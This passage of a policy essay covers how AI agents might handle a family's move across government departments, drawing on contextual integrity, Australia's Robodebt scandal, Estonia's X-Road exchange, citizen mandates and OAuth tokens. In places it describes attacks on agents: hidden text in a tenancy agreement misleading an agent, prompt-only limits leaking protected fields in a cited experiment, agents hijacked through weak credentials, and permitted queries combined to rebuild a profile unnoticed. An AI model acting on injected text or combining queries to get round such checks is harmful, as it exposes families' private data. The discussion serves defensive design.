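In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it follows the norms of the context in which people shared the information. She defines privacy by these norms rather than as secrecy or control over data. Some of the norms govern what is appropriate to reveal in a given setting, and others govern who may pass it on. Nissenbaum (2007) notes that lawyers and doctors have long written such norms into their confidentiality rules. Even a critique, *The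 Danger of Contextual Integrity*, acknowledges that the theory is now perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

The test compares a flow of information with what people in that setting are entitled to expect. Five features describe the flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what condition it moves. Here are two flows from the family's move.

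| Feature | Income statement | School note |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | Both adults | The daughter |
| Sender | Tax office | Old school |
| Recipient | Benefits agency | Benefits agency |
| Information | Last year's assessed income | Her learning difficulty |
| Condition | For this housing claim only, with both adults informed | None; the note comes attached to the school record |

The income statement passes because people who claim a means-tested benefit expect the agency to check their means, and the condition limits the figure's use to the claim. If the tax office sent the same statement to the landlord, it would break the norm even though only the recipient had changed, because tenants do not expect a landlord to see their tax assessments.

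Passing the school note to the benefits agency would be improper, because a parent tells a teacher about a learning difficulty so that the school can help the child, and the agency has no part in that. Sending the same note to the child's new school would be proper and even desirable. "Sensitive" is therefore a poor label for a database field, because the same field can be harmless or harmful depending on where it goes. The German judges similarly held that nobody can judge the importance of data without knowing the context of its use.

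The test is weaker where no settled expectation exists. Suppose an agent arranges the school place and then fills in the benefit claim. It reads the note for a proper reason, and the note is still in its working memory when it turns to the claim. Existing norms developed among people and offices, so it is unclear whether the note has already "flowed" to the benefits context or does so only if the agent writes it into the form. A cautious designer would run the two tasks separately so that the question never arises. Existing norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum favours them by default but allows a new practice to replace them if it serves the context's purposes better, and people will disagree about when it does.

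The test also applies more to how information moves than to what the recipient concludes from it. In Australia, a familiar flow of tax data led to one of the worst recent failures of automated government.

### How Robodebt turned correct figures into false debts

A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and recovered overpayments, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. In the past, when the records didn't match, an official opened the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officials reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, choosing the ones most likely to contain an overpayment.

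From 2015 the department automated most of this work and took on far more cases, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and the inquiry described below set out the method, which amounts to the following:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax office records.
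2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, or over whatever period the employer had stated.
3. Compare the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference.
5. If no acceptable explanation arrives, treat the difference as undeclared income and demand the benefit back, in many cases with a 10% penalty.

Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, because the law aimed to help people while they had little or no income. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and finds A$1,000 of "undeclared" income in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls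 by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule, for illustration), the student appears to owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though every payment was correct.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked and studied in this pattern, which was common. Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data for the inquiry and reported the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. He found that few recipients with earnings had a stable income across a financial year: under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% on the main unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights in which they earned over A$200 more or less than their average. People tend to claim benefits when they earn least, so averaging systematically moved income from their working months into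 their benefit months.

Giving people a chance to explain did not correct this. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. Other people logged on and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, but were not warned that the system would then spread it over weeks in which they had earned nothing. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

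The scheme ran until November 2019. Beach (2026), the judge in the class action, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government later refunded the money. In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. It includes compensation for people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

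### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers had introduced the scheme alongside a crackdown on welfare fraud, but Holmes found that the evidence showed very little such fraud.

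Officials knew of the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. When tribunal members later set aside debts because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, the Department of Human Services dealt with the individual cases and kept using averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave a false account of the earlier advice, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Averaging ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected it in September 2019.

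The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 cleared four of them of corrupt conduct and found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the 2015 proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

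Robodebt is clearer evidence for separating powers than for separating data. The tax office had supplied income figures for years without anything like this result, and sending the benefits department more detailed data, such as payslips for each fortnight, would have prevented the false debts. The scheme removed the official who used to check a mismatch before it became a debt. It also bypassed a second department that had reason to object, and one official had to mislead that department to do so. For an agent, this supports Estonia's distinction between reading an income figure and acting on it.

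The Robodebt inquiry did not recommend ending data matching. It questioned the legality of the data exchange between the tax office and the benefits service and told the government to take legal advice on the whole process, as King (2023) reports in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. It also wanted both bodies to document every step. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations, and rules that independent experts can examine.

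### Telling a protective silo from an accidental one

Many silos between departments protect nobody. Two departments may have bought incompatible software in different decades, or a manager may refuse to share a register because it justifies the manager's budget. Officials are likely to cite privacy when defending these silos too, so their stated reason is not much help in telling which silos protect people.

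A better test of whether a silo is protective or accidental is to suppose the two departments had a secure, free connection, and ask who would still be worse off if the data crossed it. The silo is protective, at least for that flow, if somebody can name a citizen and describe the harm, and accidental if only a department would be worse off. The benefits agency's lack of access to the daughter's school note is protective, because officials might treat the family differently once they knew. If the school office cannot look up the family's new address in the population register, that is usually accidental, since the parent has to give the school the address anyway. The exception is a parent hiding from a violent former partner, but that risk can be handled by protecting some addresses, without making every family fill in the form again.

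The information people already carry between departments on paper is good evidence of what the separation does and does not keep secret. If the benefits agency accepts a printed income statement from a parent, separating it from the tax office does not keep the income secret from the agency. It only means the parent has to deliver the statement. Delivering it does let the parent know what the agency has received, but a screen that shows the figure and requires the parent's approval before sending it would do the same with much less effort.

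The test has to consider effects, because even an unplanned barrier can protect people. The German judges accepted the census questions partly because nobody could readily link the answers to other authorities' files, and they warned that a uniform personal identifier could change their assessment. Incompatible reference numbers make it hard for anyone to compile a profile of a person's whole life, even though they look like a failure of planning and Ilves and colleagues would replace them with a standard identifier. A government that removes them should put a legal or technical barrier in their place.

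### What strict separation costs

Under strict separation, the parent still has to carry information between departments and enter the same facts several times, with a new chance of error each time. This will be hardest for people with little time, poor health or a weak command of the official language, and many of them are the people the benefits are meant for. Some will give up on money they are entitled to. Separation also makes it harder to detect someone who claims in two municipalities under slightly different names.

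A rule that makes citizens prove everything themselves can be harsher than one that lets a department make a narrow enquiry, as Robodebt showed. The department had obtained the tax data but left recipients to produce the missing evidence. It asked them for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Officials with legal powers to question employers could have obtained many of these records more easily.

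Agents create a problem for strict separation that its earlier defenders did not have to consider. If departments offer no lawful way for an agent to fetch an income statement, a parent may give it the household's passwords so that it can log in as the parent. The agent will then collect the tax assessment, the tenancy agreement and the school record in one place, perhaps on a private company's servers. Strict separation restricts what departments send to each other, but it does not stop an agent from combining their records in this way.

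## The case for narrow requests over a shared exchange

Supporters of a shared exchange want to give agents a lawful way to get an income statement, so that parents don't have to hand over the household's passwords. The records would stay with the departments that created them, and the benefits agency would ask the tax office a question instead of getting a copy of its file.

Estonia has long experience with a shared exchange, and a scandal helped shape its approach. In 1996, Estonian television showed an illegal "superdatabase" created by a hacker, according to the newcomers' guide *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016). Anyone using the database could find a home address from a name or look up the prime minister's debts. Estonia has tried to avoid central databases ever since. Its exchange, X-tee, runs on X-Road, open-source software that Deloitte says more than 20 countries have deployed.

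### One query, step by step

Before the benefits agency can ask the tax office about the family's income, it has to join the exchange and then reach an agreement with the tax office. Joining alone gives it no access to anybody's records. Veldre gives the example of a municipality that wants to return stray cats to their owners. The municipality needs separate agreements with the pet register and the population register, and it has to show the population register that it needs personal data for a public task.

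Members can also make only the requests for which the data holders offer a fixed template. The municipality can look up the owner of a particular microchip, for example, but cannot ask for a list of all the black cats in a street.

X-Road's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2015) describes what happens once the agency sends a request. Without the error handling, it comes to this:

1. The agency's information system writes a request that names the service it wants, and passes it to the agency's security server, a gateway between the agency and the rest of the exchange.
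2. The security server checks that the agency's system is registered and has presented the right certificate, a digital proof of identity. It then finds the address of the tax office's server in a directory that the exchange's operator has signed.
3. The two security servers open an encrypted connection, and each shows the other its certificate. The agency's server signs the request with the agency's key, logs it and sends it.
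4. The tax office's server checks that the requested service exists and that the agency's system may use it. It also verifies the signature, logs the request and passes it to the tax office's own system.
5. The tax office's system finds the answer. Its security server adds a hash of the request (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text), signs the reply, logs it and sends it back.
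6. The agency's server checks the signature and the hash, logs the reply and delivers it.

The hash prevents anyone at the agency from later passing off a reply about one family as a reply about another. A time-stamping authority also certifies the logs in batches, as evidence of when the messages existed. If a security server cannot get time-stamps, it stops processing messages after a set period, four hours by default, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* by the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which develops X-Road.

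The tax office grants permission in the fourth step. It decides which registered systems may use each of its services, so it could admit the agency's housing benefit system and refuse the agency's payroll system. *X-Road Architecture* (2015) lists this control by the data owner among the design goals. This control also removes a weakness of pooled data, because a careless tax official can give away only the data the tax office holds.

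### What flows over X-tee

The IT company Nortal analysed X-tee's public logs. Its *Introduction* counts 3.87 billion requests among 1,083 organisations from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 21 million a day. Nortal's *Facts & Figures* reports that 67.1% of requests went from one government body to another and that the state supplied the data in 90.2%. Nortal also counts about 1.22 million calls a day to the tax and customs board, whose busiest service deals with value added tax.

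Much of this is routine checking between computers, and the counts do not show how often a query saved someone from filling in a form or whether a request was proper. Nortal's *Methodology & limits* notes that the public logs record that a request took place, but not its legal basis or whether anyone had authorised it.

The Estonian government's promotional site claims that X-Road saves more than 1,345 years of working time annually. Spread over today's traffic, that would be between one and six seconds per request, depending on whether a "year" means working hours or a calendar year. That is not an extravagant claim, but nobody can check it because e-Estonia's *X-Road* gives no method.

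### Requests across European borders

The European Union has built an exchange for official documents needed across borders. It might help the family if they moved from Lisbon to Tallinn and an Estonian authority wanted proof from a Portuguese register, but it would not help with a move within one country. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1463* (2022) sets the technical rules for this Once-Only Technical System, named for the principle that people should have to give the state a document only once.

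The user starts an online procedure in the new country and logs in with an electronic identity. A service called the evidence broker identifies which foreign document meets the requirement, since a Portuguese certificate may have no exact Estonian equivalent. A directory lists the authorities that issue that document. After reading what the system will do, the user explicitly asks it to fetch the evidence, then views the evidence in a secure preview space and decides whether to send it. Someone who refuses can still submit the document another way. National or EU law can allow some exchanges without the request or the preview.

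The two decisions guard against different mistakes. The request ties the transfer to a procedure the user has chosen to start. The preview lets the user notice if the certificate belongs to someone else with the same name, or if it mentions a former spouse the new municipality has no reason to know about.

Roll-out is at an early stage. *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026), a Portuguese government update from May, reports that the system operates in all 27 member states, but that only 95 authorities had connected by the start of the year. It lists 255 administrative procedures and 377 types of evidence. The European Commission's *About OOTS* gives the figure "+1,000 Public Authorities" but doesn't make clear whether these have connected or are only required to. The common services went live in December 2023, but a Finnish student funding service that started in 2025 was among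 the first in real use. According to Interoperable Europe's *What is OOTS?* (2026), member states were still asking their authorities in early 2026 which procedures needed foreign evidence.

### Who should look at the preview?

The Commission's rules do not yet settle what happens when someone makes a request on another person's behalf. Representatives may use the system only once Europe has a way to handle powers of representation and mandates, and only as far as that allows. An AI agent acting for a parent would presumably have to wait for this too.

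Letting the agent prepare the request seems harmless. It can find the procedure, explain why the new municipality wants a certificate and fill in the details. The parent can then make the explicit request in one tap, if the screen shows which document will be sent and who will receive it. An instruction like "Sort out our move" would be too vague, because the parent cannot know which documents it covers.

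Letting the agent look at the preview is harder to justify. If the agent runs on a private company's servers, opening the preview sends the certificate to the company's system before the parent has agreed to send it anywhere. The agent is also a poor judge of what the parent would find embarrassing. If hidden text in the tenancy agreement has misled the agent into requesting the wrong document, it would be approving its own mistake.

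A better arrangement would have the department show the preview directly to the parent, for example in the app that holds the parent's electronic identity, and tell the agent only whether the parent had agreed. The partner would need a separate preview, because the parent has no general right to inspect the partner's tax affairs.

This brings back the problem of people approving things without reading them. How serious it is depends on what they have to read. Few people will study a whole tax assessment on a phone, but almost anyone can read a single sentence.

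### The benefit claim, asked two ways

Suppose the family can claim housing benefit if the two adults' joint assessed income last year was below €34,000. The parent earned €21,300 and the partner €9,900, a total of €31,200. The agency could check this by fetching both tax records or by asking only whether the joint income was below the limit. The figures and the contents of the tax record are invented.

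| | Full tax record | Threshold question |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Send last year's records for both adults | Was their joint assessed income last year below €34,000? |
| Reply | Two complete assessments | Yes |
| What the agency learns about income | The total, and who earned what | The total is below €34,000 |
| What else the agency learns | Employers, a second job, medical deductions, donations to a church | Nothing more about their tax affairs |
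| What the tax office learns | The family is claiming housing benefit | The same |

The threshold question also limits what other people can do with the reply. If somebody tricks the agent into forwarding it, they learn only one fact about the family. If a claimant enters a neighbour's personal number, as in the confused deputy example, the claimant still learns something they shouldn't, but much less than the neighbour's full tax assessment would reveal. The parent can also check the preview at a glance: "We will tell the benefits agency that your joint income was below €34,000."

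Estonia already runs a service of this kind. The tax board keeps a list of people with a gambling restriction, and licensed operators must check whether a customer is on it before each login or game, as Nortal describes. To decide whether to let a customer play, a casino doesn't need anyone else's name.

Many housing benefit schemes pay less as income rises, so a "yes" establishes that the family qualifies but not how much it should receive. The agency could ask for the total income of €31,200, still without employers or deductions. Or it could send the tax office the benefit formula and get back only the amount payable, though the tax office would then be doing part of the agency's job.

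Narrow answers can also hide relevant facts, a drawback their supporters tend to overlook. If the parent lost a job in January, last year's income may exceed the limit even though the family now has very little. The tax office would correctly answer "no", and the agency might refuse the claim without noticing a problem. Robodebt began with correct yearly figures that didn't show what people earned in each fortnight. A yes-or-no answer would hide even the yearly figure. The reply should therefore state the period and the definition of income, and the family should be able to see and challenge the figure behind it.

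X-tee can carry changes as well as questions, such as an update to a person's address, but a change cannot be reduced to a yes-or-no answer. A narrow permission to give up a school place has to specify the child and the school, and allow the action only after the new school has confirmed.

### What the tax office cannot see

The exchange leaves the benefits agency to control which people or software inside the agency can make a request. *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019) explains that the core software controls access at the level of organisations. The requesting organisation's own system has to identify its users and decide what each may do. The request "may" include the user's identity.

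According to Veldre, a data holder can require the personal number of whoever makes the request, or even an electronic identity check. Without either, the tax office knows that the agency's housing benefit system has requested data on two adults, but not which official made the request or whether the adults have a claim.

Like X-Road, Singapore's exchange, APEX, encrypts, signs, time-stamps and logs data and authenticates organisations and systems, according to Deloitte. A GovTech Singapore fact sheet cited by Deloitte calls APEX a centralised data-sharing portal, whereas X-Road's members exchange messages directly. A central portal lets its operator set rules in one place, but it also gives attackers a single target. In either design, authenticating a system does not reveal why one of its users wants a record.

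This division of labour is tolerable with human users because officials can be identified, supervised and dismissed, and each can open only so many files in a day. An agent inside the housing benefit system would send its requests with the same certificate as every official there. It could look up thousands of people in a morning, and because it chooses its own actions, the agency may not know in advance which requests it will make. Every request could still pass the six steps above.

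*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem in dataspaces, which are networks where organisations share data under machine-readable contracts. Gateways in these networks allow or block a transfer but do not alter its contents. Lee and Lee argue that this was acceptable when the recipient was an ordinary application, because an organisation that could be sued had written it and signed the contract. An agent is not a party to any contract, and it can call tools that its principal never listed and pass work to agents unknown to the data provider.

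The experiments used a prototype for trade documents such as customs declarations. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when the limits on them were written only into the model's instructions, and in none when software applied the limits at the point where the agent called a tool. This is unsurprising, because an instruction to ignore a field comes too late if the field is already in the model's working memory, but it matters to anyone who plans to secure a government agent with a carefully worded prompt.

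The software filter let through sensitive values outside the named fields in 7 out of 7 cases. In the family's case, a filter might strip the field for special educational needs but still pass on a remark a teacher had typed under "other comments". A yes-or-no reply avoids this because it has no comments field.

### Estonia's attempt to check the agent

An obvious repair is for the tax office to check the agent as well as the agency. This is the main business of Estonia's Reason Reserve project, which the Estonian Information System Authority divides into four areas of work:

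- How a service provider can establish whom an agent represents, and what it may access or do.
- What a provider needs to know about agents and the people or organisations responsible for them, how to share and verify that information, and whether existing tools are enough.
- Which technical standards to use, and which extra requirements to add, so that agents and public services can work together securely.
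- A test of one complete service process, including the permission checks and the evidence of what the agent did.

In the benefit claim, the first two areas would let the tax office see which agent is asking, which company or agency is responsible for it, and that it is asking on behalf of this parent for this claim. The tax office could then refuse a question about the neighbour, even from a registered system. Estonia already has some of the parts. Its Pääsuke service manages and verifies who may represent whom, though the authority says that agents need further agreements on how software may act for a person.

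The project also requires that people can stop an agent from taking further actions by withdrawing its authority. X-Road's operators can already block a security server, a member or one of a member's registered systems. But if an agent shares the housing benefit system with officials, blocking that system would stop their work too, so managers would be slow to do it. Giving the agent a separate identity would let them switch it off without affecting the officials.

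It is too early to say whether any of this will work. The project's €1 million has to cover analysis, guidance and a pilot, and the data holders would probably still have to change their own services afterwards. Testing will also be awkward. Tammisto, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* that Estonia has no test data made specifically for applications that draw on X-Road. Government bodies create their own, mostly to test their own software, and do not coordinate it. An agent that crosses departments needs test records that match, but a developer testing the family's move might find that the daughter in the population register's test data is missing from the school register's.

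### Rebuilding the file one question at a time

Critics of exchanges point out that someone allowed to ask many small questions can build a large file. For example, if the agency can choose the threshold in the threshold question, it can ask whether an income below €64,000 is also below €32,000, then keep halving the range with questions that each look as narrow as the one in the table. Six questions locate the income to within €1,000 (64,000 ÷ 2⁶), and sixteen to within a euro.

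Querying different departments builds a broader profile. Veldre mentions complex queries that involve, for example, 37 related databases, and counts a police officer's request when issuing a speeding ticket among them. e-Estonia presents police access to information from the health system, the tax authority and the business register as an advantage. Estonia has no superdatabase, but an officer's screen may briefly show something like an extract from one. The American SAVE system showed that two agencies can check every voter while each keeps its own records.

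Fixing the threshold prevents the agency from working out a person's income through repeated questions that each halve the possible range. The tax office could offer a template that contains the legal income limit and accepts one question per adult per claim. Since limits often depend on household size, the tax office would also have to get the household size from the population register. Otherwise, the agency could vary it to obtain different thresholds.

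It is much harder to stop an agent from combining permitted requests to different departments into a forbidden result. The tax office and the school each see only their own question, so neither can tell that the same agent has asked both. Lee and Lee acknowledge that their design cannot detect such a combination because it checks each action separately. They think this may be the most important of the threats they list.

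Someone could monitor every query about a person, but the list of queries would itself be sensitive. A query from a debt office followed by one from an addiction clinic reveals a good deal about the person, even without the answers. Estonia's central operator collects usage statistics and can ask a member to explain an unusual request. This should catch an agent that suddenly sends ten times as many requests as before, but it is less likely to catch one that asks a few unnecessary questions about each family.

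Only the person concerned can see the whole list without a new intrusion. Estonians can already check which agencies have viewed their information in 22 databases, and the government wants to raise that number to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). This helps only people who check, and only after an agency has viewed their information. To prevent the profile from forming, the agency would have to stop its agent from keeping answers after the task it obtained them for, and the exchange cannot control that.

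### One number for everything

The tax office can answer a question about the parent only if it knows which taxpayer the agency means. Estonia solves this by giving every resident a personal number that is shared across registers. Veldre calls such numbers the only correct way to tell apart people with the same name. The numbers also make it easy to join answers from different registers, which is why the German judges were wary of a uniform identifier in 1983.

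A system without a shared number may transmit more personal data with each request, and it is more likely to pick the wrong person. The Once-Only Technical System, for example, matches people by the identity details that come with their electronic login. Where those are not enough, it asks the user for more details and sends them to the authority that holds the evidence.

A government could also give each department a different number for the same person and have a separate office translate between them. Someone who stole files from two departments could not then match them by number alone, but might still match them by name and birth date. The translating office would learn which departments were asking about whom, so it would need strict limits on what it kept. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a country building a new system. In Estonia, organisations have built their systems around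 one number for more than two decades. Replacing it would take a huge effort, so controls on who may request data are a more realistic protection there.

### Countries without the registers

Narrow requests depend on good records. If the tax office has last year's income only on paper, or the population register still lists the family at an old address, even a perfectly scoped query will return nothing useful. Deloitte reports that more than 100 countries operate some kind of data exchange platform, but the OECD found that departments underuse their shared systems, so that number is limited evidence of actual use.

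In Latin America and the Caribbean, the problem is often more basic. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) lists fragmented old systems and weak interoperability among the region's persistent constraints, and says that citizens in many countries still carry documents between institutions. It suggests that agents could ease this before governments fully integrate their systems, by using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

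This would make connections cheaper, but it would not supply the missing records or the legal right to see them. The bank's example is a server that gives agents access to the US government's repository of official federal information. Publishing official documents to any agent is much easier than letting an agent ask about one family's income. The bank itself says that agents do not remove the need for data governance and interoperability policy.

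However, a country can start without Estonia's whole system. The benefit claim requires a tax office with usable income records, a benefits agency, a reliable way to identify the two adults and one agreed question. Two departments could build that and find out how many claims it settles before the government connects other departments.

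## The case for authority delegated by the citizen

An exchange can confirm to the tax office that a question about the parent's income comes from the benefits agency, but it cannot show whether the parent has asked for anything. Supporters of delegation want the parent to supply that proof. The agent would get its authority from the person it serves, as an accountant does from a client, and each department would check that authority before acting on a request.

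In Estonia, an accountant can already file a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has given her, so the owner never has to share a login. As Luukas Ilves (2026) points out in *Built for Delegation*, every system involved can therefore distinguish her from the owner and check what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. If the owner gives the same work to an AI agent, those systems identify only the owner. Ilves, also the lead author of *The Agentic State*, would include the agent in the arrangements that already cover the accountant.

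### What an Estonian mandate contains

As Ilves describes it, an Estonian mandate links the identifier of the person or company granting authority to the identifier of whoever receives it. It also specifies a scope and an expiry date, and in many cases the grantor signs it digitally.

A mandate identifies people by the personal code that Estonia's registers already share. Estonians do not treat these codes as secret, and they appear on invoices and class lists. A stranger who knows someone's code still needs that person's PIN and either their card or phone to log in. A mandate can therefore name both parties openly, while a separate login proves that the caller is the party it names.

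Delegated permissions can be very narrow. Ilves can grant more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Banks apply the same idea to company accounts, where one user may view the balance, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve those above a threshold. Separating preparation from approval in this way suits the moving family well, because an agent could prepare the housing benefit claim and leave the parent to approve it.

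Estonians also use mandates within families, for example to manage an elderly parent's affairs through the health portal. The system has no way to name software as the recipient of a mandate, since an AI agent has no identification code.

### The agent code, from announcement to bill

In June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to create "AI ID codes". The announcement, Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), says people should be able to restrict an assistant to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting within a financial limit, rather than having to give it access to all their rights, services and data. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* noted that the announcement did not settle who would be liable for an agent's actions or when the scheme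 would start.

Ilves, writing in a personal capacity in August, said that nobody was proposing new rights or legal personhood, in reply to some press coverage suggesting that Estonia was about to give software legal rights. In the design then under discussion, a person would request a second identifier in the same format as a personal code but from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9. A separate register would hold this identifier and link it to its owner.

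This identifier would represent all of the owner's agents. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's argument that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, and needs one lasting identity to entrust to all of them. The parent could then change AI provider mid-move without setting up every mandate again. But if the parent also had a shopping agent, it would appear under the same code as the agent handling the move, and the population register could not tell which of them had filed the notice of the move. Departments would need a separate label for each program, or the shopping agent could use authority that the parent meant for the other agent.

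By October the ministry had a draft law that was narrower than the original plan. At first, only individuals could register an agent, and only one each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The government would see how that worked before going further. Companies would have to wait, although Ilves's main example is bookkeeping and the minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, had recently made her public case with businesses in mind in an opinion piece (*Before we power businesses with AI agents*, 2026).

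The ministry allowed 12 days for comments. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft by 19 October, the business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported. The most serious objections came from Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it.

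Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, explained that to be secure, a registered agent also needs a way to log in and sign that is about as strong as an Estonian ID card. If people give broad authority to an agent with weaker protection, an attacker can take over the agent instead of defeating the card and achieve much the same thing.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. The reply fits Ilves's design better than the June announcement, which referred to "digital identities for AI agents". But it does not answer Ansper, because marking an action as a machine's work doesn't limit the action or make the machine harder to hijack.

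The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Supporters called it a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must approve the bill before it can become law.

Even a bare code would have some use. For instance, the population register could ask for a person's confirmation whenever it received a notice of a move under an agent's code. But this only works if agents use their codes, and a parent can still give an agent a login and PIN instead, without filling in any mandates. Either the official route will have to be nearly as easy, or departments will have to detect and block agents that use people's own logins.

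### A mandate for the family's move

The sample below is invented, but it uses the four elements Ilves lists. The family moves in August 2027, so "last year" means 2026.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The parent |
| Recipient | The parent's registered agent, running one named program |
| Population register | Prepare a notice of the family's move to the new address; the parent signs it |
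| Tax office | Ask whether the two adults' joint assessed income last year was below the housing benefit limit, and have the answer sent to the benefits agency |
| Benefits agency | Prepare one housing benefit claim; the parent signs the declaration |
| Municipality | Apply for a place at the new school; give up the old place only after the new school confirms |
| Passing on | The agent may pass the school application to another agent, with no wider rights |
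| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or earlier if the parent withdraws the mandate |

The line for the tax office also concerns the partner's income, so the partner needs to grant a second mandate covering only that question. The population register has to check in its own records that the parent has custody of the daughter, because a parent could write anything into a mandate.

The mandate leaves out the note about the daughter's learning difficulty, because the agent can apply for the school place without reading it.

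### How a token carries the mandate

Estonia's ID cards rely on certificates, which establish who holds a cryptographic key. MolTrust, a technology vendor, notes that a certificate does not by itself specify what the holder may do, such as spend up to €500. A government could add such limits to its certificates or put them in a separate layer. One candidate for that layer is OAuth, a family of standards that much of the software industry already uses, for example when you allow an app to read your calendar.

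OAuth uses tokens, which are signed and usually short-lived digital objects that carry a permission to the system that checks it. An authorisation server issues them. One OAuth standard, RFC 8693, describes how to exchange one token for another, and the family's agent could use it like this:

1. The agent sends the server a token that represents the parent (the "subject") and another that represents itself (the "actor"), and names the department it wants to contact.
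2. The server looks up the parent's mandate and checks that it covers the request and is still in force.
3. The server issues a new token that names both the parent and the agent.
4. The agent presents the token to the department, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission before it responds.

RFC 8693 allows the server to leave out the actor, in which case the department sees only the parent. This is impersonation, which is more secure than sharing a password but still leaves the department unable to tell who acted. A government that adopts the standard therefore has to require the actor field.

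The permission itself needs more detail than OAuth originally offered. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "read tax data", with no room to specify whose data, for which year or for which claim. A newer standard, RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured description, and one of the examples in it happens to concern tax records. Here is what the family's token for the tax office might contain, with the codes and the time put into words:

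```
subject:      the parent
actor:        the parent's agent
audience:     the tax office
expires:      3 August 2027, 10:15
permission:
  type:       housing benefit income check
  people:     the parent, the partner
  tax year:   2026
  question:   is joint income below the legal limit?
  send to:    the benefits agency
  claim:      HB-2041
```

If the server issued this token at 10:05, the agent has ten minutes to ask one question. Another department should reject the token because its audience is the tax office. The token's short life also makes it easier to withdraw authority. Once the parent cancels the mandate, the server issues no more tokens, and any that the agent already holds stop working within minutes. A thief could use a stolen token before it expires, but OAuth extensions can tie a token to a secret key held by the agent, so that a copy is useless without the key.

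RFC 8693 fits the partner less well, because a token has one subject and this question is about two people. The authorisation server would also have to find the partner's mandate before it listed the partner's name. The standard does not require this check, so whoever designs the service has to add it.

### Passing authority to another agent

The family's agent may hand the school application to a second agent that specialises in admissions. An RFC 8693 token can record this by nesting one actor inside another, so the municipality can see that the second agent is acting now and that the first one passed it the task. The municipality must base its decision only on the parent and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed just for information.

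The second agent should not have more authority than the first one gave it. One way to ensure this is for the first agent to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, trusting the server never to issue a wider one. Another is to use a token that anyone can narrow but only the issuer can widen. Google researchers published a design of this kind, called macaroons, in 2014.

It depends on a function, H, that combines a secret with a text to produce a seal. Anyone who has the secret can compute the seal, but nobody can work backwards from the seal to the secret. Suppose the municipality issues the token with a secret key k. Each new restriction uses the previous seal as its secret:

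- s₀ = H(k, "school matters for this child")
- s₁ = H(s₀, "apply for a new place only")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "until 5 August")

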